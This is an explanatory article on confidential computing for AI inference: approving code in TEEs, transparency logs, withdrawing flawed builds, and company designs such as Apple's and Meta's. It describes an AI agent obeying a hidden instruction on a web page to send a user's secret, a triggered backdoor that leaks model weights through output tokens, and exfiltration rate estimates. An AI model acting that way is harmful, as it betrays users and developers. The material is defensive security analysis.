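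Developers can distribute the weights as a container image too. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes work with the Tinfoil open-source project in which the developer encrypts and signs the weights as an image before publishing them. Red Hat says this technology is under development and doesn't promise a supported product.

### A digest or a signature in Confidential Space

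Google's Confidential Space checks a program's approval outside the base. The base is a hardened operating system that, according to Google Cloud, derives from Container-Optimized OS, Google's version of Linux for running containers. It starts the container that the operator names, and Google's attestation service describes the container in a signed token. An unapproved container can start, but it can't get the data owner's key.

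In Google's tutorial, where Primus Bank lets Secundus Bank's program query its customer data, the rule is roughly:

accept if software = Confidential Space and base label includes STABLE and operator's account = A and container signer = K

For exact-build approval, Primus would replace the last condition with "container digest = D". D identifies one container image.

Neither version names an exact base. Google gives each production image of the base one or more support labels, which Google Cloud describes as follows:

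| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| LATEST | The newest image, for about a month |
| STABLE | A supported image, for about six months |
| USABLE | Still available; an image with only this label is over six months old and unsupported |

Google recommends requiring the STABLE label, which it may remove from an image early if it finds a critical flaw. If a data owner requires LATEST, a long-running program can fail when it renews its token after a newer image appears. A data owner can require a particular software version instead, but Google advises using the labels. A data owner who requires STABLE and a container digest approves an exact program and lets Google choose the base. Anthropic's design instead fixes the base and lets a signer choose the programs.

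NCC Group (2025), a security company that tested Confidential Space for Google, found that a rule for releasing Amazon resources could admit a program running on a debug version of the base if the rule didn't require the STABLE label. The container's digest and signature would be correct, but the system underneath would lack the production version's protections. Requiring STABLE excludes debug images because they have no support labels.

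A container can also behave differently without any change to its digest. If the container's author allows it, the operator can replace the command that starts the program or change its environment variables, which are settings the program reads at startup. For example, if an inference program has a setting that logs prompts for troubleshooting, the operator could switch it on and the container's digest would still be D. Google's rule language can require that the operator has overridden nothing, or can list the exact commands allowed, but the tutorial's rule does neither.

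According to Google Cloud's *Attestation token claims*, the tokens used with Amazon's access rules can't contain both a container's digest and its signatures, so a developer that keeps the key to its weights with Amazon would have to choose between approving containers by digest and approving them by signature.

The data owner also depends on whoever checks the attestation evidence. That once had to be Google, but Confidential Space now also works with a verification service run by Intel, according to NCC Group's *Public Report*. Confidential Space supports only one NVIDIA GPU per virtual machine, which is the greater obstacle for the largest models.

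### Leaks through permitted outputs

An approved program has to send out a result, which can reveal more than the data owner intended. The program in Google's tutorial counts Primus's customers in a place that Secundus names, and returns 3 for Seattle. Secundus can learn where all of Primus's customers live by asking about one place after another. It can do this without any flaw in the TEE, using a program that Primus has signed. NCC Group's earlier review of Confidential Space excluded attacks in which the program's author takes part.

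An inference program can leak weights through the same arithmetic it uses to answer prompts. A model repeatedly multiplies lists of numbers by tables of weights. Suppose a table has the rows (3, 5) and (2, 7). Multiplying the list (0, 1) by this table gives 0 × (3, 5) + 1 × (2, 7) = (2, 7), which is the table's second row. Anyone who can choose the list and read the result can copy the table one row at a time.

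A signed program for Anthropic's virtual accelerator should therefore perform the whole calculation from prompt to answer and keep the intermediate numbers inside, rather than return the result of a single multiplication. Encrypting the results stops the inference server from reading them, but an attacker who also controlled the API server might be able to read them. The untrusted server can also request signed programs in an order their authors didn't expect, so reviewers have to consider programs in combination as well as individually.

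A malicious signed program could hide weights in its answers. For example, it could behave normally until a prompt contained a secret phrase, then choose tokens that encoded part of the weights. The thief would need only an ordinary customer account to collect them.

The size of the permitted output determines how long this takes. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that the largest models have between hundreds of billions and a few trillion parameters. A model with one trillion parameters, stored in two bytes each, occupies 2 terabytes. If the model chooses each token from 65,536 possibilities, a token can carry at most two bytes. At 100 tokens per second for each answer, the times are:

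| What may leave the protected machines | Maximum leak rate | Time to leak 2 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Anything, over a 10-gigabit network link | 1.25 GB per second | 27 minutes |
| One answer at a time, with a two-byte probability for every possible token | 13 MB per second | 42 hours |
| 1,000 answers at a time, tokens only | 200 KB per second | 116 days |
| Anything, up to RAND's example limit of 5 percent of the weights per year | 3.2 KB per second | 20 years |
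| One answer at a time, tokens only | 200 bytes per second | 317 years |

Returning only the chosen token, instead of a probability for every possible token, makes the leak 65,536 times slower. But someone has to check that the program returns a token. Anthropic's loader is deliberately independent of the model's architecture, so it may not be able to tell a token from two bytes of the weights. It could limit the size of each result and leave the engineers who review the program to check that the result is a token.

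A limit on total outbound traffic works without any need to interpret the data. In May 2025, Anthropic activated a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3, partly to prevent the theft of weights (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). They included limits on outbound traffic (Crouse, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, 2025). A month later, Anthropic suggested that it might add another such limit at the trusted loader.

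The limit has to be kept where neither the signed program nor the attacker can change it. On Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, a file on the host lists the outside services that an enclave may contact. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the list can be too permissive or out of date. Even a perfect list wouldn't stop a dishonest provider, who controls the host and can edit the file. If the loader enforces the limit, the key server can check for it through the loader's measurement.

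Legitimate traffic determines how strict the limit can be. A service that produces 1,000 answers at once sends out about 63 times as much as RAND's example allows. The developer could divide the service among 63 sites, each with its own copy of the weights and its own limit. But if the same malicious program ran at every site, each could leak a different part of the weights, and the thief would again have a full copy in 116 days. (Training is harder still to limit this way, because it has to produce a whole new set of weights.)

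Bandwidth limits also do little to protect small secrets. At 200 bytes per second, a 2,000-byte patient record leaks in ten seconds. The key that decrypts the weights may be only 32 bytes long, which fits into 16 tokens. If a container fetches this key and decrypts the weights itself, it could leak the key in one short answer, and a thief who has already copied the encrypted weights from the provider's storage could then decrypt the whole model. Anthropic's loader avoids this if it keeps the key in its own memory and gives the signed programs access only to the decrypted weights.

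## Public logs of approved code

When a developer approves builds with its signature, outsiders may never learn that a particular build exists. When the hospital keeps its own list of exact builds, it learns of each one but has to update the list for every release. A transparency log, a public record that anyone can read and nobody can quietly alter, offers a compromise. The developer adds the measurement of each build it approves, and the hospital's software uses this rule:

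accept if measurement ∈ G and debugging = off

With a public log, the hospital's software accepts any build whose measurement appears in the log. This resembles exact-build approval, except that the developer can add builds without asking the hospital, so a new release works as soon as the developer logs it. In return, the hospital can see every build that its software would accept. The developer can still make a special build that records the hospital's prompts, but must publish its measurement in the log before the hospital's software will accept it.

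### A small Merkle tree

A log of a million 32-byte hashes takes 32 megabytes, too much to download for every connection. Most logs therefore use a Merkle tree, which lets the software check a single entry with very little data. The log's operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until only one hash, called the root, remains.

The toy hash from the discussion of measurement registers also works here. It writes two numbers side by side, divides the resulting number by 97 and keeps the remainder. Suppose the log contains four builds, with measurements 12, 46, 80 and 65.

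| Pair | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First two builds | 1246 mod 97 | 82 |
| Last two builds | 8065 mod 97 | 14 |
| The two results | 8214 mod 97 | 66 (the root) |

The operator signs the root, 66, together with the number of entries. To prove that build 46 is in the log, the operator supplies 12 and 14, which form an inclusion proof. The hospital's software combines 12 with 46 to get 82, combines 82 with 14 to get 66, and confirms that this matches the signed root.

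If the TEE is running an unlogged build with measurement 49, the same proof gives 85 and then 75, so the software refuses to send the prompt. As before, a cheater could get around the toy hash, but there is no known practical way to get around a real one.

Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. A log of eight builds needs three hashes, and a log of a million needs about 20 (2²⁰ is 1,048,576), which take up 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash. *OpenPcc* measured about 3 microseconds for one hash with SHA-512, so checking 20 would take roughly 60 microseconds.

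The tree also shows whether the operator has altered old entries. Suppose the developer adds four more builds, 21, 07, 33 and 90. These combine to 11, and the new root is 6611 mod 97, or 15. Software that has saved the old root, 66, needs only the number 11 to confirm that the old tree is the unchanged left half of the new one. This is called a consistency proof. If the operator had replaced 46 with 49, the left half would have come to 75, and the operator could not have connected the new root to 66.

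The complete check before the hospital sends a prompt has four steps:

1. The software verifies the attestation report, as it would without a log.
2. It takes the measurement from the report and uses the inclusion proof to calculate a root.
3. It compares the result with the root that the log's operator signed, using a public key built into the software.
4. It encrypts the prompt to the TEE only if everything matches.

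The untrusted host can supply the proof, because a false proof gives the wrong root. A key server can make the same check before it releases the data key for the weights.

### Exposure after the fact

A log's operator usually doesn't read the code, so its signature confirms only that a build was logged, not that the build is safe. Anyone with authority to add entries can log a malicious build, and every TEE that runs the build will then have valid proof that it was logged. The log doesn't stop anyone from approving the build, and it helps expose the build only if someone checks the entries.

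By watching its own log, the developer can spot entries it never made, such as a program logged by a thief using its stolen credentials. Website owners find fraudulent certificates in much the same way, by checking the public logs of web certificates. Watching the log catches outsiders quickly but doesn't help when the developer itself is dishonest. In that case, someone else has to obtain the build and examine it.

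Late discovery is a more serious problem for weights than for prompts. As calculated earlier, a program with unrestricted use of a 10-gigabit link can send out a 2-terabyte model in 27 minutes. If the developer notices the strange log entry the next morning, the weights will already have been stolen. A company that runs a service under its own name may avoid recording prompts for fear of exposure, but a thief with a stolen key has no reputation to protect.

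The key server could reduce this risk by refusing any build whose log entry is less than a day old. The developer would then have a day to notice the entry and block the build. But an urgent security fix would also have to wait a day, while the flawed build stayed in service.

### Split views and witnesses

A log's operator might show different logs to different people. Suppose the log has four entries and root 66. The operator shows the public the continuation above, with builds 21, 07, 33 and 90 and root 15, but shows the hospital a version with root 73, in which build 49, which records prompts, replaces build 21.

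Both versions contain the original four entries, so the operator can give a valid consistency proof from 66 to either root. The hospital's software accepts build 49, and researchers who read the public version never see that build. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) calls this a split view. It also describes rollback, in which the operator presents an old but valid version to hide recent entries.

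Readers can expose a split view by comparing the roots they have received, but by then the hospital may have sent its prompts. Independent witnesses can stop the deception before that happens. A witness is an organisation that remembers the last root it signed and signs a new one only with proof that the new tree extends the old one. A witness that has signed root 15 for eight entries will refuse to sign root 73 for eight entries. It will also refuse any later tree with build 49 in the fifth position, because no such tree extends the one with root 15.

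Suppose the hospital's software requires signatures from two of three witnesses, and so does everyone else's. Any two pairs of witnesses share at least one member, so the operator can maintain two versions of the log only if some witness signs both. A witness is cheap to run because it doesn't need to read or store any code. The hospital should choose witnesses that the developer doesn't control and that a single court probably couldn't compel together.

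### CORDE's binding to one log

A log can also run inside a TEE, where attested code keeps track of the latest entries and the operator can't interfere. But a dishonest provider could start two such logs. Both would run the correct code and pass attestation, so the provider could write to one and show the user the other.

CORDE, the system that Shiina and colleagues built, closes this gap by logging disclosures of user data rather than approved code. Before an AI agent in the TEE sends anything derived from a user's data to an outside service or the provider, it must record the exact contents, the recipient and the reason. The user can read the record later.

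In their demonstration, a user gives an agent a secret, tells it not to send the secret to anyone, and then asks for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contains a hidden instruction to send the secret to another address, and the agent obeys it. The agent's answer gives only the opening hours, but the user finds the secret in the logged text of the second web request. Because of the log, the provider could not conceal the leak, although the secret had already been sent.

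CORDE ties the agent to one log as follows:

1. The log generates a pair of keys inside its own TEE. The public key serves as the log's identity.
2. Each copy of the inference service starts with one log's public key and expected measurement, and cannot change them while it runs.
3. Before sending any data, the user checks the inference service's attestation and asks which log it uses.
4. When the user later retrieves records, the log's signatures must lead back to the same public key.

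A second log would have a different key, so its records would fail the last check. CORDE also numbers each user's records. When the user asks for them, the log signs the latest number together with a fresh random value from the user. If the signed number is 7 and the provider delivers six records, the user knows that one is missing. The random value stops the provider from reusing an old answer.

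Shiina and colleagues tested the system on 723 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent uses simulated versions of services such as Amazon and Spotify. An average task took 153.66 seconds without the log and 154.34 with it, an increase of 0.44 percent. Each record took about 43 milliseconds, and an average task needed 18 to 19 records. An agent on a faster model would spend a larger share of its time waiting for the log. All 13,402 requests that reached the simulated services matched a record in the log. The agent completed only 13 percent of the tasks with or without the log, so the test is good evidence of how much time logging adds but not of how a more capable agent would use the log.

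A log of approved builds could use the same binding. The TEE would include the identity of its code log in the attestation report, and an auditor could confirm that the log they read is the one that controls the service. But the design depends on the hardware that protects the log, so an attacker who could forge an attestation report with methods like *TEE.fail* or *DDRop* could set up a false log. Outside witnesses don't depend on any chip's attestation. CORDE's log also loses its signing key if crashes destroy too many of its machines, and the replacement log has a new identity that can't be used to verify the old records.

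CORDE doesn't determine which code is acceptable. The user needs trustworthy reference values for both the inference service and the log. Shiina and colleagues suggest publishing these values in a separate transparency log, as Apple does.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Private Cloud Compute handles requests that are too demanding for Apple devices to process themselves. In June 2024, Apple promised to publish the software image of every production build (quoted in Willison, 2024). It also promised that users' devices would send data only to servers that could prove they were running publicly listed software.

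Apple approves the builds and puts their measurements in a log that it describes as append-only and tamper-proof. According to a copy of Apple's text on the ComputerBase forum, Apple will publish the images within 90 days of logging or when the relevant software updates become available, whichever comes first. Researchers can therefore see immediately that a new build exists, but may have to wait up to three months to examine it.

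Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes a virtual research environment for examining builds, which runs on a Mac with an Apple chip and at least 16 gigabytes of memory. Researchers can use it to list the releases, check the log's consistency, download a release's programs and start the release in a virtual machine. They can also modify the software and send prompts to demonstration models.

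Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* adds two design rules that make the log more useful. First, staff must have no way to increase their access to a running server, for example by loading extra software, even during a serious outage. Otherwise, the logged image could be harmless while a program loaded later read the prompts. Second, an attacker must be unable to choose which users' requests reach a compromised server. An attack on one user then has to put many others at risk, which makes the attack more likely to be noticed.

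Outsiders can't rebuild Apple's images, and *OpenPcc* objects that Apple vouches for its own hardware. Apple does this through its own certificate authority, and an insider who could misuse that authority might certify a false report containing the measurement of a logged build. Neither the log nor its inclusion proofs would reveal that the report was false.

### Meta's Private Processing

WhatsApp's end-to-end encryption prevents Meta from reading messages, so Meta's servers can't summarise them either. Meta's Private Processing system handles tasks like this inside TEEs on AMD processors and NVIDIA H100 chips. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, updated October 2026) gives more detail on logging than Apple's public descriptions.

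Meta sends the hash of each new item to Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. Cloudflare adds a timestamp, records the hash and returns a signature. The TEE later includes that signature in its attestation evidence, and WhatsApp checks it with a Cloudflare public key built into the app. The app also checks AMD's signature on the attestation report and requires a minimum version of AMD's firmware.

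The service uses a base and separate containers, like the designs in the previous section. A loader in the base image admits a container only if its hash matches the expected value and has a valid Cloudflare signature. Each kind of item has its own section of the log. The app accepts only a build from the section for the server it contacts, so Meta can't substitute a logged build meant for another purpose. (The product ID does this job in signer approval.)

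| Item in Meta's log | Can eligible researchers examine it? |
|---|---|
| Programs | Yes |
| Lists of withdrawn items | Yes |
| Identities of authorised machines | Yes |
| AI models | No |
| System prompts (standing instructions to a model) | No |

The list of machines resembles the precaution against stolen hardware keys that Chuang and colleagues suggested after *TEE.fail*.

Researchers can see that Meta has changed a model or prompt, but not what changed in it. Meta keeps only the models and prompts private and says they include no executable code, but they can still affect privacy. For example, Private Processing can search the web, and a system prompt might influence which words from a conversation go into a search query.

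Cloudflare's log, which Meta calls a simple log maintained by a third party, is not a Merkle tree. Anyone can ask Cloudflare for the latest entries, but the app relies on Cloudflare's signature and has no inclusion proof. If Cloudflare signed a hash and left it out of the entries it showed to researchers, the app would not detect the omission. Hiding a hash this way would require both Meta and Cloudflare to take part, or Cloudflare to make a serious mistake. This makes the log safer than one Meta runs alone, though witnesses would make the deception harder.

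Meta promises that an attempt to weaken the service's confidentiality will either stop data from reaching the service or become publicly discoverable. It releases a new base image every week, and each one expires within weeks. Meta says it may delay giving researchers an image, typically for up to 90 days, when the image contains a security fix that another company has disclosed in confidence. Researchers might then receive the image only after it has gone out of use, which makes discovery through the log less certain.

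Trail of Bits, a security company, reviewed Meta's Private Processing and rated the lack of reproducible builds a high-severity problem because it could let a back door go unnoticed. Meta has since made some progress, but its builds were still not fully reproducible in late 2025. Researchers who receive a program have to analyse the compiled file because they can't confirm which source code it came from.

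Trail of Bits also found weaknesses that a perfect log would not have fixed. Attestation reports originally included no challenge from the user's device, so an attacker who extracted a server's connection key could have kept using it with an old report. Meta has corrected this by having the device supply a fresh random number. A malicious server could also give each user a different encryption key and recognise the user by it, which would undermine the anonymous routing that Meta relies on to stop anyone from directing a chosen user to a compromised machine. In the October 2026 design, the app gets those encryption keys from Fastly, an outside company.

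Apple and Meta each supply the program that checks the log for their own service. A user who distrusts Meta's servers still has to trust the WhatsApp app to perform the check, and researchers have to examine the app as well as the log.

### Google, Microsoft and OpenAI

Google's Private AI Compute offers less for outsiders to inspect. *OpenPcc* found no published source or programs, so even a researcher with a complete list of measurements could not match them to code. The main outside evidence is an NCC Group audit, which Google has published in summary. If Google doesn't publish its builds, users have to trust Google that today's servers run the code NCC Group examined.

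According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026), Microsoft's Azure confidential inference service has a public attestation policy that specifies the approved versions of the model, the inference software and the system prompt. Covering the system prompt helps because changing it can alter a service's behaviour without any new code. But a public policy gives less protection than a log if its owner can replace it without leaving a record. A customer who reads the policy today would not know what it permitted last week, or whether another customer received a different one.

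OpenAI announced a related system, Private Safety Processing, in August 2026. It looks for misuse across a customer's related requests and reports only the category and severity of what it finds to OpenAI's staff. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), which previews the system, doesn't explain who approves the code that reads the requests. Shiina and colleagues report that OpenAI's September 2026 white paper limits each review to predefined signals, but that how much information many reviews could disclose in total remains an open issue. Approval matters because a new build could add categories or put more detail into each signal.

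OpenAI is also testing Private Inference, which hides prompts during processing. In November 2026, IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步* reported that OpenAI had not yet disclosed how the service works. Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds such systems, lists software updates and trust boundaries among their challenges in *Improving Safety with Privacy*.

The services from Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft all aim to protect users' data. The same TEEs could protect weights, but the key server has to check the log before it releases the key to the weights. A check on the user's device can't protect them, because a thief inside the provider could obtain the key and load the weights into an unlogged program on a spare server. No user would connect to that server, so no user's device would check the program's measurement.

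### *OpenPcc*'s comparison and prototype

In June 2026, *OpenPcc* compared six designs for confidential inference, using only public material. Three came from companies and three were academic prototypes. The grades for the company designs, and for *OpenPcc* itself, were:

| Property | Apple | Google | Anthropic | *OpenPcc* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the inference machine can decrypt prompts | Full | Full | Partial | Full |
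| The service deletes user data after each request | Full | Full | Partial | Full |
| Outsiders can reproduce the build | Partial | None | None | Full |
| Requests don't identify the user | Full | Full | None | Full |
| Users can check the machine by attestation | Full | Full | None | Full |
| The operator doesn't vouch for its own hardware | None | Full | Full | Full |
| Others can buy the hardware | None | Partial | Partial | Full |

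The comparison concludes that none of the six designs lets an outsider rebuild the running program from source and match its measurement bit for bit. But the academic prototypes received full marks for reproducibility. The conclusion is consistent with those marks only if it is about complete services, because none of the prototypes is a complete service.

*OpenPcc* gives itself full marks based on what its design is supposed to achieve, but its prototype would not earn them for reproducibility or anonymity. The paper's discussion of future work acknowledges that the prototype starts from an ordinary Debian image, which is not reproducible, and that it still needs a transparency log. The prototype also reveals the user's internet address to the gateway, because the relay that would hide it doesn't exist yet.

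The performance measurements are more reliable, though they come from one computer with one H100 and a small model. The baseline ran the same serving software with the hardware protections switched off. Across 16 combinations of prompt length and batch size, the median delay before the first word of an answer rose by 6.73 percent, and the median loss of speed after that was 3.78 percent. The largest increase in delay was 28.9 percent, for a single short prompt, because the fixed overhead was large relative to the little processing the prompt required.

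Attestation took about two seconds, or 3.3 seconds from a cold start. A service doesn't have to repeat it for every prompt, because the gateway can reuse a signed result for up to five minutes. The user's software needs only about 1.5 milliseconds to check that result, and an inclusion proof would add very little to that.

Making the builds reproducible is the harder task. Tools exist for making each layer of the software reproducible, but *OpenPcc* says nobody has yet combined them at production scale so that independent rebuilds give the same final TDX measurement. A log shared by many operators would also have to accept several current builds at once, for different models and versions of the inference software. Apple's log avoids this because it contains only Apple's own images.

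## Updating, withdrawing and rolling back approved code

Even a single developer usually runs several versions of its software at once, because nobody can update every machine at the same moment. Suppose the cloud provider is partway through an update and is running three firmware versions. The developer allows four versions of the driver (the software through which a virtual machine operates the AI chip) and five of its inference program. If one measurement covers the whole system, each combination has a different measurement, so an exact list needs 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 entries. If the hardware measures each component separately, the key server can use three lists with 3 + 4 + 5 = 12 entries in total.

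| Change | One list of whole systems | One list per component |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60 entries | 12 entries |
| Add a sixth inference program | Add 12 | Add 1 |
| Withdraw one of the original drivers | Delete 15 | Delete 1 |

Separate lists work only if the attestation evidence covers each component separately. Nitro, for example, has separate registers for the kernel and the applications, so a developer can keep a list for each.

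The developer then loses control over which versions run together. Suppose driver 2 relies on the firmware to erase the AI chip's memory after a crash, but firmware 1 doesn't erase it. Each is harmless in other combinations, but together they leave weights where the next program can read them. Both are on their lists, so the key server accepts the 5 systems, out of 60 possible, that contain both. A dishonest administrator, who chooses what to start, can pick one of those five even if the developer never tested it.

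The developer could add a rule that refuses firmware 1 with driver 2, but only after discovering the problem. A more cautious developer could list tested pairs of firmware and driver, and keep a separate list of inference programs. That takes at most 12 + 5 = 17 entries.

### A flaw in 28 of 40 builds

In a hypothetical example, a developer signs 40 builds of its inference program in a year. Build 12 introduces a flaw that lets an attacker take over the program by sending it malformed data. The developer discovers the flaw while build 39 is in service and fixes it in build 40. The 28 builds from 12 to 39 all have the flaw, and every one has a valid signature and the right product ID.

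| Approval rule after the release of build 40 | Builds accepted | Flawed builds accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Signer K, no minimum version | 1 to 40 | 28 |
| Signer K, version ≥ 2, where only build 40 has number 2 | 40 | 0 |
| Signer K, version ≥ 1, because build 40 still has number 1 | 1 to 40 | 28 |
| Exact list of the current and previous builds | 39 and 40 | 1 |
| The same list after the developer deletes build 39 | 40 | 0 |
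| Exact list from which nobody ever deletes anything | 1 to 40 | 28 |

The security version number is separate from the build number. A developer normally raises it only when a release fixes a security flaw, so builds 1 to 39 can all have security version 1. If build 40 fixes a security flaw but the engineer mistakes it for an ordinary bug, build 40 also gets security version 1, and no minimum security version can allow build 40 while blocking build 39. The developer can correct this later by giving build 41 security version 2. On SGX, the developer can also re-sign build 40 with security version 2 without changing its measurement, because the number is in the signed record that comes with the program, not in the measured code.

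A short exact list is less vulnerable to this mistake. When build 41 comes out, the list changes to builds 40 and 41, so build 39 loses approval whether or not anybody knew about the flaw. A developer that uses signer approval can get the same effect by raising the security version number with every release and keeping the minimum one step behind. But then somebody has to edit the rule every nine days, which signer approval was supposed to avoid.

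Exact lists also make it easier to return to an older build. Suppose build 40 keeps crashing and the developer wants to return to build 11, the last one before the flaw. With an exact list, the developer adds build 11's measurement. With a minimum version, the developer would have to either lower the minimum to 1, which would also readmit the 28 flawed builds, or re-sign build 11 with a higher number. Build 11 would be nearly nine months old by then, so it might lack fixes for other flaws.

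### An emergency patch

Suppose the developer finishes build 40 on a Monday morning, while build 39 is running on 200 of the provider's machines. The hospital has its own rule for approving builds to receive its prompts.

| Step | Signer approval | Exact-build approval |
|---|---|---|
| Approve build 40 | The developer signs it with security version number 2 | The developer and the hospital each add its measurement to their lists |
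| Replace build 39 | The provider restarts the machines with build 40 | The provider restarts the machines with build 40 |
| Withdraw build 39 | The developer and the hospital each raise their minimum to 2 | The developer and the hospital each delete build 39 from their lists |

Signer approval saves time at the first step. If the hospital's security team needs until Wednesday to examine build 40, exact-build approval forces the developer either to keep some machines on build 39 for the hospital, despite the known flaw, or to leave the hospital without the service for two days. Under signer approval, the hospital's software accepts build 40 immediately.

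Under both rules, the developer has to make an edit to withdraw build 39, and the weights are at risk until then. Replacing the old build protects against an outside hacker who can only send requests to the service. But the provider's dishonest administrator can still start build 39 on a spare server and exploit the flaw there. He can do this until the key server refuses build 39, even if the provider patched the other 200 machines within an hour.

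If the developer withdraws build 39 before the provider has replaced it, machines already running it continue to work because they already have the data key. Any machine that crashes and restarts with build 39 can't get the key, so the service loses that machine's capacity until the provider installs build 40 on it. A developer might accept this loss to protect very valuable weights.

### Machines that already hold the key

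A running machine keeps the data key and the decrypted weights in its protected memory, and editing the approval rule removes neither. Somebody has to restart the machine or switch it off, and the provider controls the power. A dishonest provider could claim to have restarted all 200 machines but leave one running build 39. The key server's log would show how many machines had obtained the key while running build 40, but not whether all copies of build 39 had stopped.

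The developer could make each approval temporary. The inference program would erase the key and the weights unless it passed a new attestation check every hour. After the developer withdrew build 39, every intact copy would stop within an hour. But the program has to do the erasing itself, so an attacker who had taken control of it could skip that step.

An attacker who has the old data key and a copy of the old encrypted file can still decrypt the model after the developer encrypts the weights again with a new key. The developer can limit the damage in advance by using different keys for different models. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also advise against protecting too many copies of a model with the same key, because anyone who steals that key may be able to decrypt everything it protects.

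### Bringing back an old build

Pattern Labs and Anthropic call the administrator's use of an old build a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack. He might keep a copy of build 25 and wait for the developer to announce a security fix. He can then compare builds 39 and 40 to help locate the flaw. He starts build 25 in a genuine TEE, and the hardware correctly reports its measurement, signer and version. If the key server still accepts build 25, it releases the data key. The administrator then sends the malformed data, takes over the program and copies the weights.

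The attack works without a stolen signing key or a forged attestation report, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend removing a program's access to the decryption key when the program is retired, taking extra care if a security flaw is the reason.

Under either rule, a developer can easily forget that a build is still approved. An exact list might still contain a build made for one customer's trial two years ago, or a second key server in another region might have a list that nobody updated. An auditor can find such entries by reading the lists and asking why each build is there. A signer rule doesn't list builds, so the auditor needs the signing service's records to find out which ones it admits. If those records are incomplete, the developer may not know about every build that can obtain its weights.

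Expiry dates reduce the need for someone to remember to withdraw old approvals. Meta's base images for Private Processing, for example, expire within weeks. But a working service can stop if somebody forgets to renew an entry.

A transparency log complicates withdrawal because it is append-only, so the developer can't delete build 39 from it. Software that accepts every logged build therefore needs a separate list of withdrawn builds and must make sure the list is current. Otherwise the untrusted host could supply last month's copy, which would have a valid signature but no entry for build 39.

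In the design with a fixed base, the key server receives only the base's measurement, 31, and the base admits any program signed with K. Raising a minimum version at the key server has no effect on those programs unless the base also reports their versions. If the minimum is part of the base's code, raising it changes the base's measurement, so the developer has to add the new measurement to the key server's list and delete 31. If 31 stays on the list, the administrator can start the old base and load any of the 28 flawed builds.

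An attacker can also try to roll back the approval rule. Suppose a key server runs inside a TEE without permanent storage and saves its list of approved builds on the host's disk, encrypted and signed. The host can't forge a list, but it can restore the copy from before build 39 was withdrawn. To detect this, the key server needs to check the list's version against a record that the host can't reset, such as a hardware counter that only goes up or a copy kept by independent servers.

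### Data saved by older versions

The security version number also limits which SGX storage keys a program can obtain. The processor can derive a storage key from the signer, the product ID and a security version number. A program can request the key for its own version number or any lower one, so a new release can read what an older one saved. The processor rejects requests for a higher number.

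Suppose build 39 has the number 1 and build 40 the number 2:

| Data encrypted under | Can build 39 read it? | Can build 40 read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Number 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Number 2 | No | Yes |

An attacker who rolls back to build 39 therefore can't read what build 40 has saved. If the developer forgets to raise the number when releasing the fix, both builds get the same storage key, and the flawed build 39 can read everything build 40 has saved.

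The arrangement doesn't protect data that the older version had already saved. Suppose build 39 stored the data key for the weights on the machine's disk so that it could restart without contacting the key server. Build 40 reads the file, encrypts the data key again under number 2 and deletes the original. But the administrator controls the disk and may have kept a copy of the original file. He can then start build 39, which can still read that copy, and exploit the flaw to get the data key. Raising the minimum at the key server doesn't stop him, because build 39 doesn't contact the server. To make withdrawal effective, the inference program should request the data key from the key server each time it starts and never save it on the machine.

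SGX can also tie a storage key to the exact measurement, so that only the same build can read the data. This keeps a flawed older build from reading a newer build's files, but it also keeps the newer build from reading the older one's. The old build would have to transfer its data to the new one before shutting down, or the new one would have to obtain everything again. This matters little for an inference program that gets its weights and keys from outside, but a program that stores customers' records on the machine could lose them in a routine update.

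### BlackLotus and the old Windows boot managers

Windows PCs have had the same problem with old signed code on a much larger scale. The firmware of a PC with Secure Boot has a list of certificates whose signatures it accepts and a deny list of certificates and individual files it refuses. One of the accepted certificates, Windows Production PCA 2011, signs the Windows boot manager, the program that starts the operating system. The firmware therefore approves the boot manager by signer, with no minimum version, and uses the deny list to exclude known bad builds.

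In January 2022, Microsoft fixed a flaw called Baton Drop in the Windows boot manager. More than a year later, ESET's *BlackLotus UEFI bootkit* (2023) reported that malware called BlackLotus was using the flaw to bypass Secure Boot on fully patched Windows 11 computers. BlackLotus is a bootkit, malware that loads before the operating system and can disable protections that start later. An attacker needs administrator rights or physical access to install it. Microsoft had corrected the boot manager but had not put the old versions on the deny list, so an attacker could install an old version and the firmware would accept its signature. The US National Security Agency's *BlackLotus Mitigation Guide* (2023) warned administrators not to consider the threat fully fixed.

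Microsoft began to withdraw the old boot managers in May 2023, but left the protection off by default. Microsoft's *Guidance related to Secure Boot Manager changes associated with CVE-2023-24932* (2023) planned to enforce it in three phases, to reduce the effect on customers. The company's instructions for administrators, Microsoft's *How to manage the Windows Boot Manager revocations for Secure Boot changes* (2023), have changed many times since and give several reasons for caution:

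- Existing recovery drives and installation disks contain old boot managers, so they stop working until someone updates them.
- Some firmware fails to update its deny list. Microsoft blocked the change on certain HP and Qualcomm-based machines for this reason.
- Some VMware virtual machines fail to start afterwards.
- Some computers ask for the recovery key to their encrypted disk, which the owner may not have.
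- The change is permanent while Secure Boot stays on, and even reformatting the disk doesn't undo it.

Microsoft tells businesses that it can't test every combination of hardware and firmware, so it asks them to try the change on at least one device of each type first.

Microsoft first tried to deny the vulnerable boot managers individually. In the 40-build example, that would take 28 entries, and missing one would leave the attacker a usable build. In April 2024 the company switched to denying the 2011 certificate, which it called a more reliable way to exclude every earlier boot manager. But this also excludes the good boot managers signed with that certificate, so each PC first needs a new certificate and a boot manager signed with it.

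In July 2024, Microsoft also introduced a security version number for the boot manager. The firmware stores the lowest acceptable number, and a boot manager with a lower number refuses to run. The boot manager makes this comparison itself, so only the deny list can stop older versions that lack the check. A key server can refuse a build of any age, because the server makes the comparison instead of the build.

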